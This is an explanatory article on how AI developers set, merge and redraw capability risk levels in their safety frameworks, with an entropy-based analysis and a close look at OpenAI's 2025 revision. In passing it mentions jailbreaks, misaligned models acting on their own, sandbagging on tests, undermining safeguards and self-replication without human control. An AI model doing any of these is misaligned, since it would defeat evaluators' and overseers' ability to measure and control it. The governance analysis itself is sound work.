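# How AI developers remove and redraw risk levels in their safety frameworks

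## What is a risk level in a developer's safety framework?

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what safeguards each finding requires. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for such capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework that September, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit to publish frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks, nine of which set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since borrowed from the practice, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance institute GovAI.

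### From a capability to a label

Developers divide the dangers of AI into risk categories, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research. Within each category they define one or more capability thresholds, and a model that reaches a threshold moves to the next level. The levels in a category make up its scale.

OpenAI (2023) published a typical scale for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model at Low is about as useful to a weapon-maker as a textbook or a search engine. At Medium, it gives meaningful help to people who are already experts. A model reaches High if it can help anyone with basic training, roughly an introductory undergraduate course, to create a known threat, or if it enables an expert to develop a new one. It reaches Critical if it enables anyone, even without training, to create a known threat, if it enables the development of novel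 agents of the most dangerous class, or if it can run the whole production cycle without a human.

These thresholds describe what people could do with a model's help. No test measures that directly, since a developer can't, for example, give biology students a model and wait to see whether any of them builds a weapon. Developers instead run evaluations, which test for things that should accompany the dangerous capability, and then judge which side of the threshold the model falls on. The developer's decision that a model is at a given level is called a designation.

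### One model, from test to release

Take an invented model, Heron, whose developer follows the procedure in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The question is whether Heron is High in biology.

Engineers first prepare a version of Heron that almost never refuses a request, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. They run automated tests on this version, including questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. The team has already set a cutoff score of, say, 70 percent, which OpenAI calls an "indicative threshold". Heron scores 76 percent, up from 58 for its predecessor.

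Staff put the score in a Capabilities Report, together with anything that might make it misleading (perhaps some of the questions had leaked into Heron's training data). The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The panel either decides whether Heron has crossed the threshold or asks for a "deep dive", a slower and more expensive investigation. Here it asks for a laboratory study with harmless materials. Novices working with Heron complete more of the steps than novices with only a search engine, and the panel designates Heron High.

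Staff then list the ways in which Heron could contribute to a biological attack, match each with a safeguard, and measure how well it works. Security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. Misuse protections include training the model to refuse, monitoring conversations and vetting users. Other safeguards protect against a misaligned model, one that takes harmful actions of its own accord. For a model rated High in biology, OpenAI requires security controls, and also misuse protections before the model is released outside the company. Heron's developer writes up its tests of the safeguards in a Safeguards Report, the panel judges whether the remaining risk is small enough, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. If the panel had put Heron at Critical, OpenAI's rules would have called for a halt to further development until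 the company had specified safeguards good enough for that level.

The people who decide whether to go ahead generally work for the company or sit on its board. OpenAI's leadership can also decide without the panel, though the board may reverse the decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide by approving written Risk Reports, which they then share with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission. The board and the Trust must both approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it.

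### The three jobs of a level

The most obvious purpose of a risk level is to trigger safeguards. OpenAI decided in 2023 that it would release only models that scored Medium or below once safeguards were in place, and would continue developing only those at High or below. Anthropic (2023) committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever its models' capabilities got ahead of the protections for their level. Such rules are attractive because the company sets them before a finished model and a launch date create pressure to release.

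A level can also inform outsiders. Few people can interpret a score on a virology test, but a government official or a security team can act on "High" or "Critical". In August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached Critical in cybersecurity. Its earlier models had reached High. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), the company made the announcement to be open with the public and the safety and security communities. To understand it, readers had to know that Critical was the level above High.

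Risk levels also let developers track how fast models are approaching the dangerous part of the scale. Some safeguards, especially tight security, take so long to build that a developer needs to start before a model crosses the threshold. OpenAI therefore planned a regularly updated scorecard and forecasts of future risk levels. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) describes "early warning evaluations", which a model should pass some way before it reaches the threshold. The company aimed to repeat them with every sixfold increase in effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

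A single level need not serve all of these purposes. Under OpenAI's 2023 rules, a model that moved from Low to Medium could still be released and developed further, so the move triggered nothing. OpenAI gave roughly this reason when it dropped both levels in 2025. The move could still have informed outsiders or shown which way the models were heading. Conversely, if every new model is immediately rated High, the High safeguards apply each time, as they should, but the public learns nothing new from the rating.

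### Before safeguards and after them

Heron can look very dangerous or fairly safe depending on whether testers evaluate it with its safeguards. OpenAI originally asked its staff to run the same evaluations on a model with and without its safeguards and enter both scores in the scorecard. Heron might have scored High without safeguards and Medium with them, and the Medium score would have permitted its release.

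In 2025 OpenAI dropped this method, describing it as "flawed". The flaw is probably that a model that refuses to answer does badly on a test of knowledge it still has, and a successful jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the refusals) makes that knowledge available again. OpenAI now rates the capability of the unprotected model and assesses each safeguard separately. Google DeepMind similarly distinguishes "inherent" risk, before its mitigations, from "residual" risk, after them, and measures models against its levels at the inherent stage.

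The change matters when comparing labels from different years. OpenAI's 2023 rules barred the release of a model still rated High with its safeguards in place. A High model can now be sold to the public, because the rating describes what the model could do if its protections failed. The rating does not measure how well those protections work, which may differ considerably between two High models.

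Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are primarily sets of safety measures, as the company noted in 2023. It described "ASL-3 model" as shorthand for a model whose capabilities call for the ASL-3 measures. From the start, Google DeepMind kept its capability levels separate from its protections, which it numbered from 0 to 4 for security and from 0 to 3 for deployment.

### Reached, or merely not ruled out

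Suppose the laboratory study of Heron had been inconclusive. The developer could treat Heron as below High until it had better evidence, or it could apply the High safeguards anyway. The second option would be a precautionary designation, which a developer makes because it could not rule out the higher level, even though it has not shown that the model reached it.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections while stating that it had not determined whether the model needed them. Its safety framework required stronger protections both for models that had reached a threshold and for models that the company had not yet found to be sufficiently far below it. Anthropic explained in its fuller report that it chose these protections because Opus 4 clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on the key tests. The company could remove the protections if later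 testing showed that the model was below the threshold.

In its August 2026 announcement about Astra, OpenAI likewise said that it could not rule out the Critical level. By 1 September it had more evidence, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model met the threshold.

To show that a model has reached a threshold, a developer needs a positive demonstration, such as a working attack on a well-defended system. Ruling a threshold out requires tests hard enough that failing them is evidence that the model is below the threshold. If a model passes every test, the developer may have neither kind of evidence, because the tests were too easy to show whether the model has reached the threshold. Anthropic (2026) described this difficulty in February, when it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research. The company wrote that confidently ruling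 out that threshold was becoming harder and rested on assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Rating a model "High" as a precaution makes sense for safety, because a mistake leads only to some unnecessary protection and a few annoyed customers. But it makes the label less informative, since "High" now covers both models that have demonstrated the capability and models whose level nobody could determine.

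### Designation inflation

A framework might measure capability on a scale where High begins at 60 points and Critical at 120. If a developer released four models in a row that scored 52, 62, 75 and 90, the first would be designated below High and the other three High. The 10-point rise from the first model to the second would change the designation, but the 28-point rise from the second to the fourth would not.

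This is designation inflation, in which successive models crowd into the same elevated level and the label becomes less informative about each of them. It only partly resembles grade inflation in schools, where the same essay earns a better mark than it used to. In this example, the models did improve and every designation is correct, but the scale has no threshold between 60 and 120 to show the improvement. Precaution can add inflation closer to the school kind, by giving a model a higher label than its score alone would earn. If the tests are accurate only to within ten points, the developer cannot rule out High for the model at 52 either, and a careful developer will give all four models the same label.

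The scale has lost discrimination, the ability to distinguish models that differ in capability or in the safeguards they need. If one set of protections suits every model between 60 and 120, the trigger still works, and the scale is only less useful for informing and tracking. If the model at 90 needs stronger protections than the model at 62, the trigger has failed too. The scale still has headroom, meaning levels that no released model has reached, because Critical is empty, but an outsider who sees only the labels cannot tell whether the newest model is 3 or 30 points below it.

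A developer can change such a scale in three basic ways. It can split a level, for instance by adding a threshold at 80, which would separate the last model from the two before it. It can move a threshold. If High started at 70, for example, the model at 62 would no longer count as High. Or it can merge two levels into one, which removes some detail, though perhaps none that anyone was using.

### The first scales

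The companies wrote their first scales largely before the models described by the upper levels existed. Anthropic loosely based its levels on the American biosafety levels for laboratories, but noted that the highest biosafety levels cover existing pathogens, while the higher ASLs referred to systems that nobody had built. Anthropic therefore defined three levels, named the rest, and promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model. OpenAI defined its whole scale at once, but called its thresholds from Medium upwards "speculative" and expected to refine them.

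The three companies also organized their levels differently. OpenAI used a separate four-level scale for each of its four risk categories. Anthropic used one scale for the model as a whole. Google DeepMind defined only the points at which danger becomes severe, which it called Critical Capability Levels, so a model that reached none of them had no level.

| Developer | First published | Names of levels | Number of levels |
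|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | ASL-1, ASL-2, ASL-3, ASL-4, ASL-5+ | 5 named, 3 of them defined |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Low, Medium, High, Critical | 4 in each risk category |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Critical Capability Levels, numbered 1 or 2 | 7 in all; only machine learning research has a level 2 |

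## How can we tell whether a change of levels makes designations more informative?

A test of whether a revision makes designations more informative has to measure how widely models spread across the levels. The number of levels is a poor guide to how well a scale sorts models, since successive models may all be assigned the same one.

### Measuring the spread

Shannon entropy, a standard measure from information theory, does this. Take a group of releases and work out the share of them, p, at each level. The entropy of their designations is

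H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over every level that contains at least one model. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If half the models are High and half are Critical, learning a model's label gives one bit. If the models divide evenly among four levels, the label gives two bits, because it takes two yes-or-no questions to find the right level (is it in the upper half of the scale, and is it the higher level of that half?). If every model is High, H is zero, since anyone could have guessed the label.

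Raising 2 to the power H gives the number of equally full levels that would be just as informative, which is easier to picture than H itself. A scale with an H of 1 is as informative as one with two equally full levels, however many levels it defines.

### Ten invented releases

Suppose a developer releases ten models in a row, which score 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 on a test of a dangerous capability. Thresholds at 25, 55 and 85 create four levels, which hold two, three, three and two models, from lowest to highest. A level with two of the ten models contributes 0.2 × 2.32, or 0.46 bits, and a level with three contributes 0.3 × 1.74, or 0.52 bits. The total is 1.97 bits, close to the maximum of 2 for four levels.

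If the developer merges Levels 1 and 2, the new bottom level holds five models and H falls to 1.49 bits. The old threshold at 25 split those five models into groups of two and three, which provided 0.97 bits of information about them. Because they are half of the releases, the merge lowers H by half of 0.97 bits.

A developer that revises its scale after the tenth release probably cares more about recent models than about the early ones. The last five score from 60 to 100, with three in Level 3 and two in Level 4. The entropy of their designations is 0.97 bits both before and after the merge, because none of them was near the removed threshold. Splitting Level 3 at 65 raises it to 1.52 bits by separating the model at 60 from those at 70 and 80.

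The developer could get the same improvement without an extra level by raising the threshold from 55 to 65. The model at 60 would then drop into Level 2. Across all ten releases, the designations would become slightly less informative because Level 2 would contain more models.

The next five releases score from 110 to 150. They all fall in the top level, and H is zero under every version of the scale.

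| Version of the scale | All ten releases (10–100) | Last five (60–100) | Next five (110–150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original thresholds at 25, 55 and 85 | 1.97 bits | 0.97 | 0 |
| Levels 1 and 2 merged | 1.49 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Level 3 split at 65 | 2.25 | 1.52 | 0 |
| Threshold at 55 moved to 65 | 1.92 | 1.52 | 0 |
| Merge and split together | 1.76 | 1.52 | 0 |

The bottom row shows how much the result depends on which models are included. A developer that merges the two lowest levels and splits Level 3 still has four levels, but the labels become less informative across all ten models and more informative across the last five. The recent releases are usually the better group for judging a revision, because people are still deciding what to do about those models. The comparison should also use the same releases on both scales, since otherwise an improvement may come from the models rather than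 the thresholds.

### What entropy leaves out

Entropy does not depend on whether the designations are correct. If a developer assigned four levels by rolling a four-sided die, the entropy over many releases would be nearly 2 bits, but the labels would be worthless. All of the entropy in the invented example is information about capability because every score is exact, whereas with real tests some of it is noise.

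The noise can be large. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, judged by how long a human expert would need, at which the model should succeed half the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the interval is wide because the model could already do most of the tasks and because the human times for many of the longest tasks were guessed rather than measured.

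On a hypothetical scale whose levels begin at 1, 8 and 64 hours, the interval for Opus 4.6 would span all three levels. The best estimate would put the model in the middle level, and a strict precautionary rule would put it in the top one. Adding thresholds at 16 and 32 hours would create more labels, but the developer would have no good way to choose between them. Splitting levels more finely than the tests can measure may raise H while adding very little information.

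Precaution alone need not make designations much less informative. If the developer of the ten invented models always allowed for an error of ten points, the models at 20, 50 and 80 would each move up a level, and H would fall only from 1.97 to 1.90 bits. A constant allowance has the same effect as lowering every threshold by ten points. Designations lose more information when uncertainty grows as models become too capable for the tests to measure, because the developer then has to give all of those models the highest level it can't rule out.

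Entropy also depends only on how often each level is used, not on what the levels mean. Separating a model as useful as a textbook from one that helps experts counts the same as separating High from Critical, though a mistake about the second pair could be far more serious. An empty level adds nothing to H, even if it is the one that matters most. Similarly, a smoke alarm that has stayed silent all year has an entropy of zero but is still worth keeping.

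Finally, developers release few major models, so the figures are rough, and a difference of a tenth of a bit between two real scales probably means nothing. For example, H is zero if five models are all in one level, but 0.72 bits if one of them is in a different level.

### What each change can do

A merge can never add information about a given set of models, even if the old labels were full of mistakes, because anyone who knows a model's old label can work out its new one. The merge loses information unless at least one of the merged levels contains none of the models, since otherwise the old labels can't all be recovered from the new ones.

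There is an exception when the scale affects which things get a rating at all. In *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) showed that the public can be better informed when certifiers measure quality finely but publish only a grade such as "pass". This is because producers of middling quality are more willing to apply for a coarse grade than for an exact mark. An AI developer might similarly publish more designations if each one revealed less. The argument seems weak for a developer whose own framework already commits it to testing its major models, and stronger for voluntary certification by an outside body.

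Splitting a level never removes information, but it adds information only if the new threshold falls between models in that level. Splitting Level 1 at 15 would separate the models at 10 and 20, but it would not help anyone understand the latest five releases.

Shifting a threshold can make designations more informative for some models and less informative for others. If the developer moved the top threshold from 85 to 125, the five newest models would split into groups of two and three, and their entropy would rise from zero to 0.97 bits. But the five models before them, which range from 60 to 100, would all be in Level 3, and their entropy would fall from 0.97 bits to zero. The shift may still be worthwhile if nobody uses the older models any more.

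If models keep improving, none of these changes will keep designations informative indefinitely, because models will eventually pass the highest threshold. A developer can add higher levels in advance, but those levels don't distinguish between models until some model reaches them, and the developer has to describe capabilities that nobody has yet seen.

METR had the same problem with its test tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a larger set, released in January, that increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The new tasks made estimates for the most capable models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. On 8 May, a little over three months after the release, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements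 above 16 hours were unreliable. METR has since moved to harder tasks, on which the best public models reached 27 hours by November.

### How long a split lasts

A new threshold stops distinguishing between new models once all of them exceed it. If the developer has also set a higher threshold, how long the level between the two stays useful depends on how quickly models reach the higher one.

Time horizons allow a rough estimate of how long a level would last. Suppose each level began at eight times the time horizon of the level below, which is three doublings. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, so three doublings would take about 11 months. A developer that released a major model every two months would put five or six of them in the same level before one reached the next. If it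 split the level in half to tell them apart, each half would last less than six months.

How long a level lasts depends on the pace of progress. In METR's January data, the time horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, and at that rate the same level would have lasted about 19 months. For models since 2024, the doubling time was 89 days, which shortens this to about 9 months. Forecasters who follow the field closely have misjudged the pace. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that the best model would reach a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she already thought this was much too conservative.

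Log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, changed pace even more abruptly. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that it fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A level 0.022 wide would have lasted a year at the old pace and about seven weeks at the new one. A developer that had set its thresholds in 2025 by extending the trend would have greatly overestimated how long each level would last.

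The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. If that also holds for the November figure, the estimate of 11 months could be off by about one month. The horizons of individual models were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one human tester and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or more than four months of progress. So a developer might know quite well how long models will stay in a level and still be unsure when the first one entered it.

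Some doublings in task length may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling. Today's leading models are well past that range, so the simple calculation is more reasonable for them than for the models of 2023.

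A larger problem is that developers do not define their thresholds by task length, and nobody knows how many doublings separate High from Critical in biology. METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, but models start from very different horizons in different fields. The 11 months are a rough sign that a new level may last closer to a year than to a decade.

### When losing a distinction costs nothing

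Information helps with a decision only if it could change what somebody does. Suppose Levels 1 and 2 in the invented scale both require routine security and nothing else. The developer will then protect a model scoring 20 in the same way as one scoring 40. Merging the two levels loses 0.49 bits across the ten releases, but every model keeps the same safeguards, and the developer no longer has to test for the boundary between them. OpenAI relied on this argument when it dropped its two lowest levels.

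Now suppose that Level 2 also requires monitoring, which costs $1 million per model. After the merge, the developer has to treat all five models alike, so the loss of 0.49 bits now has a practical consequence. The developer can monitor all five, which wastes $2 million on the two that didn't need it, or monitor none, which leaves three models without a protection they did need.

Splitting Level 3 at 65 makes the labels more informative, but if models on both sides of the new threshold need the same protections, the split does not change how safe they are. Higher entropy does not always make levels more useful for choosing safeguards, so a revision needs checking for both.

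Outsiders make decisions that a safety framework doesn't list. A health ministry may be deciding when to stockpile vaccines, and a software company when to hire more security staff. If the ten models came out three months apart, the original labels would change at the third release, when a model first reached Level 2, and again at the sixth (Level 3) and ninth (Level 4). After the merge, the first change would come at the sixth release, so anyone who had treated Level 2 as an early warning would lose nine months' notice.

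A developer that merges levels can make up for the lost information by publishing test scores or forecasts, which contain more detail than any label. Outsiders lose the most from a merge when they had only the label.

### Comparing models across versions

Any revision may also change what a label means. If a developer raises the threshold for Level 3 from 55 to 65, a model that scored 60 before the change would have been labeled Level 3, but a small model that scored 62 afterward would get Level 2. Readers who compared the two labels would conclude that the small model was less capable, even though it scored higher.

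METR's switch to its new tasks in January shows how large such effects can be. The estimated horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while that of GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, from 138 minutes to 214. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times GPT-4's on the old tasks and 59 times on the new ones, although the models and most of the tasks were the same. Dividing GPT-5's new figure by GPT-4's old one would give 25, which doesn't match the ratio on either set of tasks.

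The remedy is to rate old models on the new scale. After a merge, this takes no extra work because each old label corresponds to exactly one new label. After a split or a shift, the developer needs to check the old scores, but only for models near the threshold that changed. Outsiders can't do this if the developer published only "Level 3" and not the underlying score of 60. If the tests have also changed, someone has to run the new tests on the old models.

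METR did this for only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and very old ones such as GPT-2 would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. METR also skipped models that were far behind the leading ones when they were released. To estimate the trend since 2019, it combined the old figures for the earliest models with the new figures for the rest. An AI developer is better placed than METR because it can keep the weights of its own models after withdrawing them from sale.

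If a developer can no longer test its old models, it can rate its newest models on both the old and new scales for a while. METR did something similar when it replaced the software that runs its tests. It ran five models on the same tasks under both systems, and the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 122 minutes under the old software and 164 under the new. Without those double runs, part of that difference might have been mistaken for progress.

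## Why did OpenAI drop its Low and Medium levels in 2025?

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which has two named levels instead of four. The company said it removed Low and Medium because they played no part in its decisions. In the same revision it changed what High and Critical mean, stopped tracking persuasion and rewrote the rule on which models it can release. These other changes probably matter more for safety than removing the two levels.

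### Four levels in four risk categories

Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in four risk categories: cybersecurity; persuasion; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and do AI research without people. The highest of the four ratings became the model's overall rating. OpenAI would release a model only if its overall rating was Medium or below with safeguards in place.

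OpenAI wanted more than one warning threshold because it expected that "monitoring gradations of risk" would help it get ahead of growing threats and fit its safeguards to them more closely.

The levels were far apart, though. In cybersecurity, a Medium model "increases the productivity of operators", for instance by more than halving the time they need for key parts of an attack. A High model finds and develops "proofs-of-concept for high-value exploits against hardened targets" with no human help, or carries out a whole attack from a detailed plan. One of OpenAI's examples of a high-value exploit was a way to break into an iPhone without its owner tapping on anything. Medium therefore covered models ranging from one that speeds up a professional hacker to one just short of doing some of a hacker's hardest work alone. Persuasion had a similar gap. A Medium model's writing is about as persuasive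 as a typical newspaper opinion piece, while a High model is as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent".

Some early readers thought the upper thresholds were too high. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, called the definitions of High and Critical "pretty alarming". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, welcomed the document in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* but objected to the Critical thresholds and to the High threshold for autonomy. Mowshowitz was later one of the few people to defend the Medium level.

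### Was every model Medium?

OpenAI publishes a system card with each major model, describing the model's tests and safeguards. The table shows the designations in five cards from before the revision.

| Model | System card | Weapons | Cybersecurity | Persuasion | Autonomy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Low | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |
| o1 | December 2024 | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |
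| o3-mini | January 2025 | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Deep research | February 2025 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |

OpenAI rated GPT-4o Medium overall because of a borderline result in one category, persuasion, since a model's overall rating was its highest rating in any category. According to the *GPT-4o System Card*, OpenAI tested whether the model's articles and chatbots could change people's political opinions. They were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but they did better in 3 of 12 comparisons, and OpenAI judged that this put the model slightly over the Medium threshold. The voice version stayed at Low. In a study of more than 3,800 people, its audio clips shifted opinions 78 percent as much as human recordings did, and its conversations 65 percent as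 much as conversations with a person.

The later models reached Medium in more categories. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) rates o1 Medium for weapons because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. The smaller o1-mini and the earlier o1-preview had the same ratings as o1 in all four categories. Sherwood News' *How risky are OpenAI's new o1 models* covered these results under the heading "Medium is the new Low".

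In January, o3-mini became the first model to reach Medium in autonomy, because it was better at coding and research engineering. OpenAI added that the model still did badly on tests of real machine learning research, which it would have to pass to reach High. A month later, deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, became the first model to reach Medium in cybersecurity.

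So Medium was the usual overall rating, and all five of these models received it. The overall rating therefore had an entropy of zero and did not distinguish between them. The category ratings varied more, with only 12 of the 20 at Medium. Entropy was zero for persuasion, 0.72 bits each for cybersecurity and weapons, and 0.97 bits for autonomy. Only o1 and GPT-4.5 had the same ratings in all four categories, so the combined ratings had an entropy of 1.92 bits, nearly that of a scale with four equally used levels. These figures are rough because they come from only five models, but the combined entropy is clearly above zero.

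At least in cybersecurity, models rated Low and Medium also differed in how well they performed. OpenAI tested them on capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. The four models rated Low solved between 0 and 21 percent of the college-level challenges. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) reports that deep research, which was rated Medium, solved 55 percent of the college-level challenges and 47 percent of the professional-level ones without web access. With web access, it solved 70 percent of the professional-level challenges, but OpenAI attributed the improvement mainly to hints and answers the model had found online. OpenAI changed the set of challenges slightly over the period, and GPT-4o had 10 attempts at each challenge while the other models had 12, but neither difference seems big enough to explain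 the gap between deep research and the models rated Low.

In the weapons category, the Medium rating already covered models with quite different capabilities. OpenAI rated both o1 and deep research Medium and justified the ratings in almost the same words, saying the models could help experts with planning. But for deep research it added that several tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices to create known biological threats, which would make them High, and that it expected them to cross that threshold soon. Two days after publishing this warning, OpenAI (2025) also rated GPT-4.5 Medium, although it did worse than o1, o3-mini and deep research on most of the tests for dangerous capabilities. The rating didn't show which Medium model was close to High, so readers had to study the system cards to find out.

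### The two levels that remain

In version 2, OpenAI gives High and Critical a general meaning that applies to every risk category. A High model significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates a new kind of danger "with no ready precedent". The table paraphrases the specific thresholds.

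| Risk category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond the tools available in 2021, to create a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new attacks on hardened targets when given only a goal |
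| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

Two thresholds still create three groups of models, because a model can be below both. OpenAI therefore merged Low and Medium into one unnamed level. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, which covers the first models released under version 2, reports only that neither model reached High in any category.

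The safeguards for a High model now depend on the category. In cybersecurity, OpenAI requires the same security controls and misuse protections as in biology, plus protection against a misaligned model before using the model on a large scale inside the company. For self-improvement, it requires only the security controls. Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI could therefore sell access to a model rated High in self-improvement without adding misuse protections.

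### The thresholds that moved

OpenAI presented the loss of Low and Medium as a change of terms, but it also shifted the thresholds above them.

In biology and chemistry, OpenAI raised its High and Critical thresholds by removing some of the ways to reach them. Under the 2023 rules, a model was rated High if it enabled an expert to develop any new threat, even a weak one, because OpenAI saw this as an early sign of worse threats. Now a new threat counts only if it is highly dangerous, and the model is then rated Critical. A model that helps experts invent weak new threats but doesn't help novices has therefore dropped from High to the unnamed level. A model that enabled completely untrained people to create a known threat used to be Critical, and under the new wording it would presumably be High.

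In a change that works in the opposite direction, OpenAI now compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Without a fixed date, each new model might look harmless because the previous one already offered much the same help. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thought the biological and chemical thresholds had become stronger and made more sense. The fixed date supports that view, although the shorter lists of qualifying capabilities do not.

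In cybersecurity, the Critical threshold became easier to reach. A model once had to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", which no attacker could fully demonstrate. Now it only has to do so in many hardened critical systems. The High threshold became easier to reach in two ways and harder in one. The targets need only be "reasonably" hardened and the vulnerabilities need only be useful, not high-value, but the model now has to automate the exploitation, where a proof of concept used to be enough. Mowshowitz considered the new cybersecurity wording essentially the same as the old.

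The self-improvement category changed the most, because OpenAI changed what it measures. Previously, to be rated High in autonomy, a model had to complete an open-ended research task in OpenAI's own code that was a significant step towards self-improvement, whereas now it must make the whole research staff more productive to be rated High in self-improvement. Neither threshold is strictly higher, because a model could save every researcher hours of routine work without finishing an open-ended project, or finish one but be too slow or expensive for everyday use.

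OpenAI did raise its Critical threshold for AI research. In 2023, a model met it by doing AI research fully autonomously, and OpenAI's example was finding and confirming a way to train models with half the computation. Version 2 requires a superhuman AI researcher or a sustained fivefold acceleration in AI development. Mowshowitz calculated that if OpenAI relied on the acceleration test, a new generation of models took four weeks, and the company waited several months to confirm the pace, at least three generations would pass before it declared the threshold crossed. OpenAI calls acceleration a lagging indicator and the superhuman researcher the leading one, so the calculation applies only if the company misses the earlier sign.

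A High rating from before April 2025 therefore does not mean quite the same as a later one.

### Dangers that no longer have a level

OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the danger it poses is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Several dangers that had levels in 2023 did not meet all five criteria.

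In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI moved some abilities into "research categories", which it studies but does not rate. It split the old autonomy category, keeping levels for self-improvement but not for long-range autonomy or the ability to survive and replicate without human control. OpenAI considered the threat models for those last two abilities too immature for full tracking. In 2023, it classed a model as Critical if the model could profitably survive and replicate with minimal instructions. Under version 2, OpenAI's listed response to such an ability is to make it a tracked category, which would then need thresholds.

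OpenAI also made nuclear and radiological weapons a research category, mainly because it cannot study nuclear weapons fully without classified information. It added new research categories for undermining safeguards and for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests. Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI should at least define High and Critical for all of these categories, even if it doesn't yet know how to measure them.

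Persuasion disappeared from the framework altogether. OpenAI said that it would handle the danger through its rules for how models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. It also argued that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole, such as laws on labelling where content comes from. (Manipulation has since returned in a document that the company wrote for legal compliance.)

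OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit its criteria, but did not say which ones it failed to meet. Mowshowitz suspected that it failed the requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy. A misleading advertising campaign, for example, does its damage slowly, and people can counter it. He objected that this reasoning does not hold for a very persuasive model, because it might already have persuaded the people who ought to stop it. OpenAI's Critical threshold had described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, and Mowshowitz didn't see how society could prepare for that.

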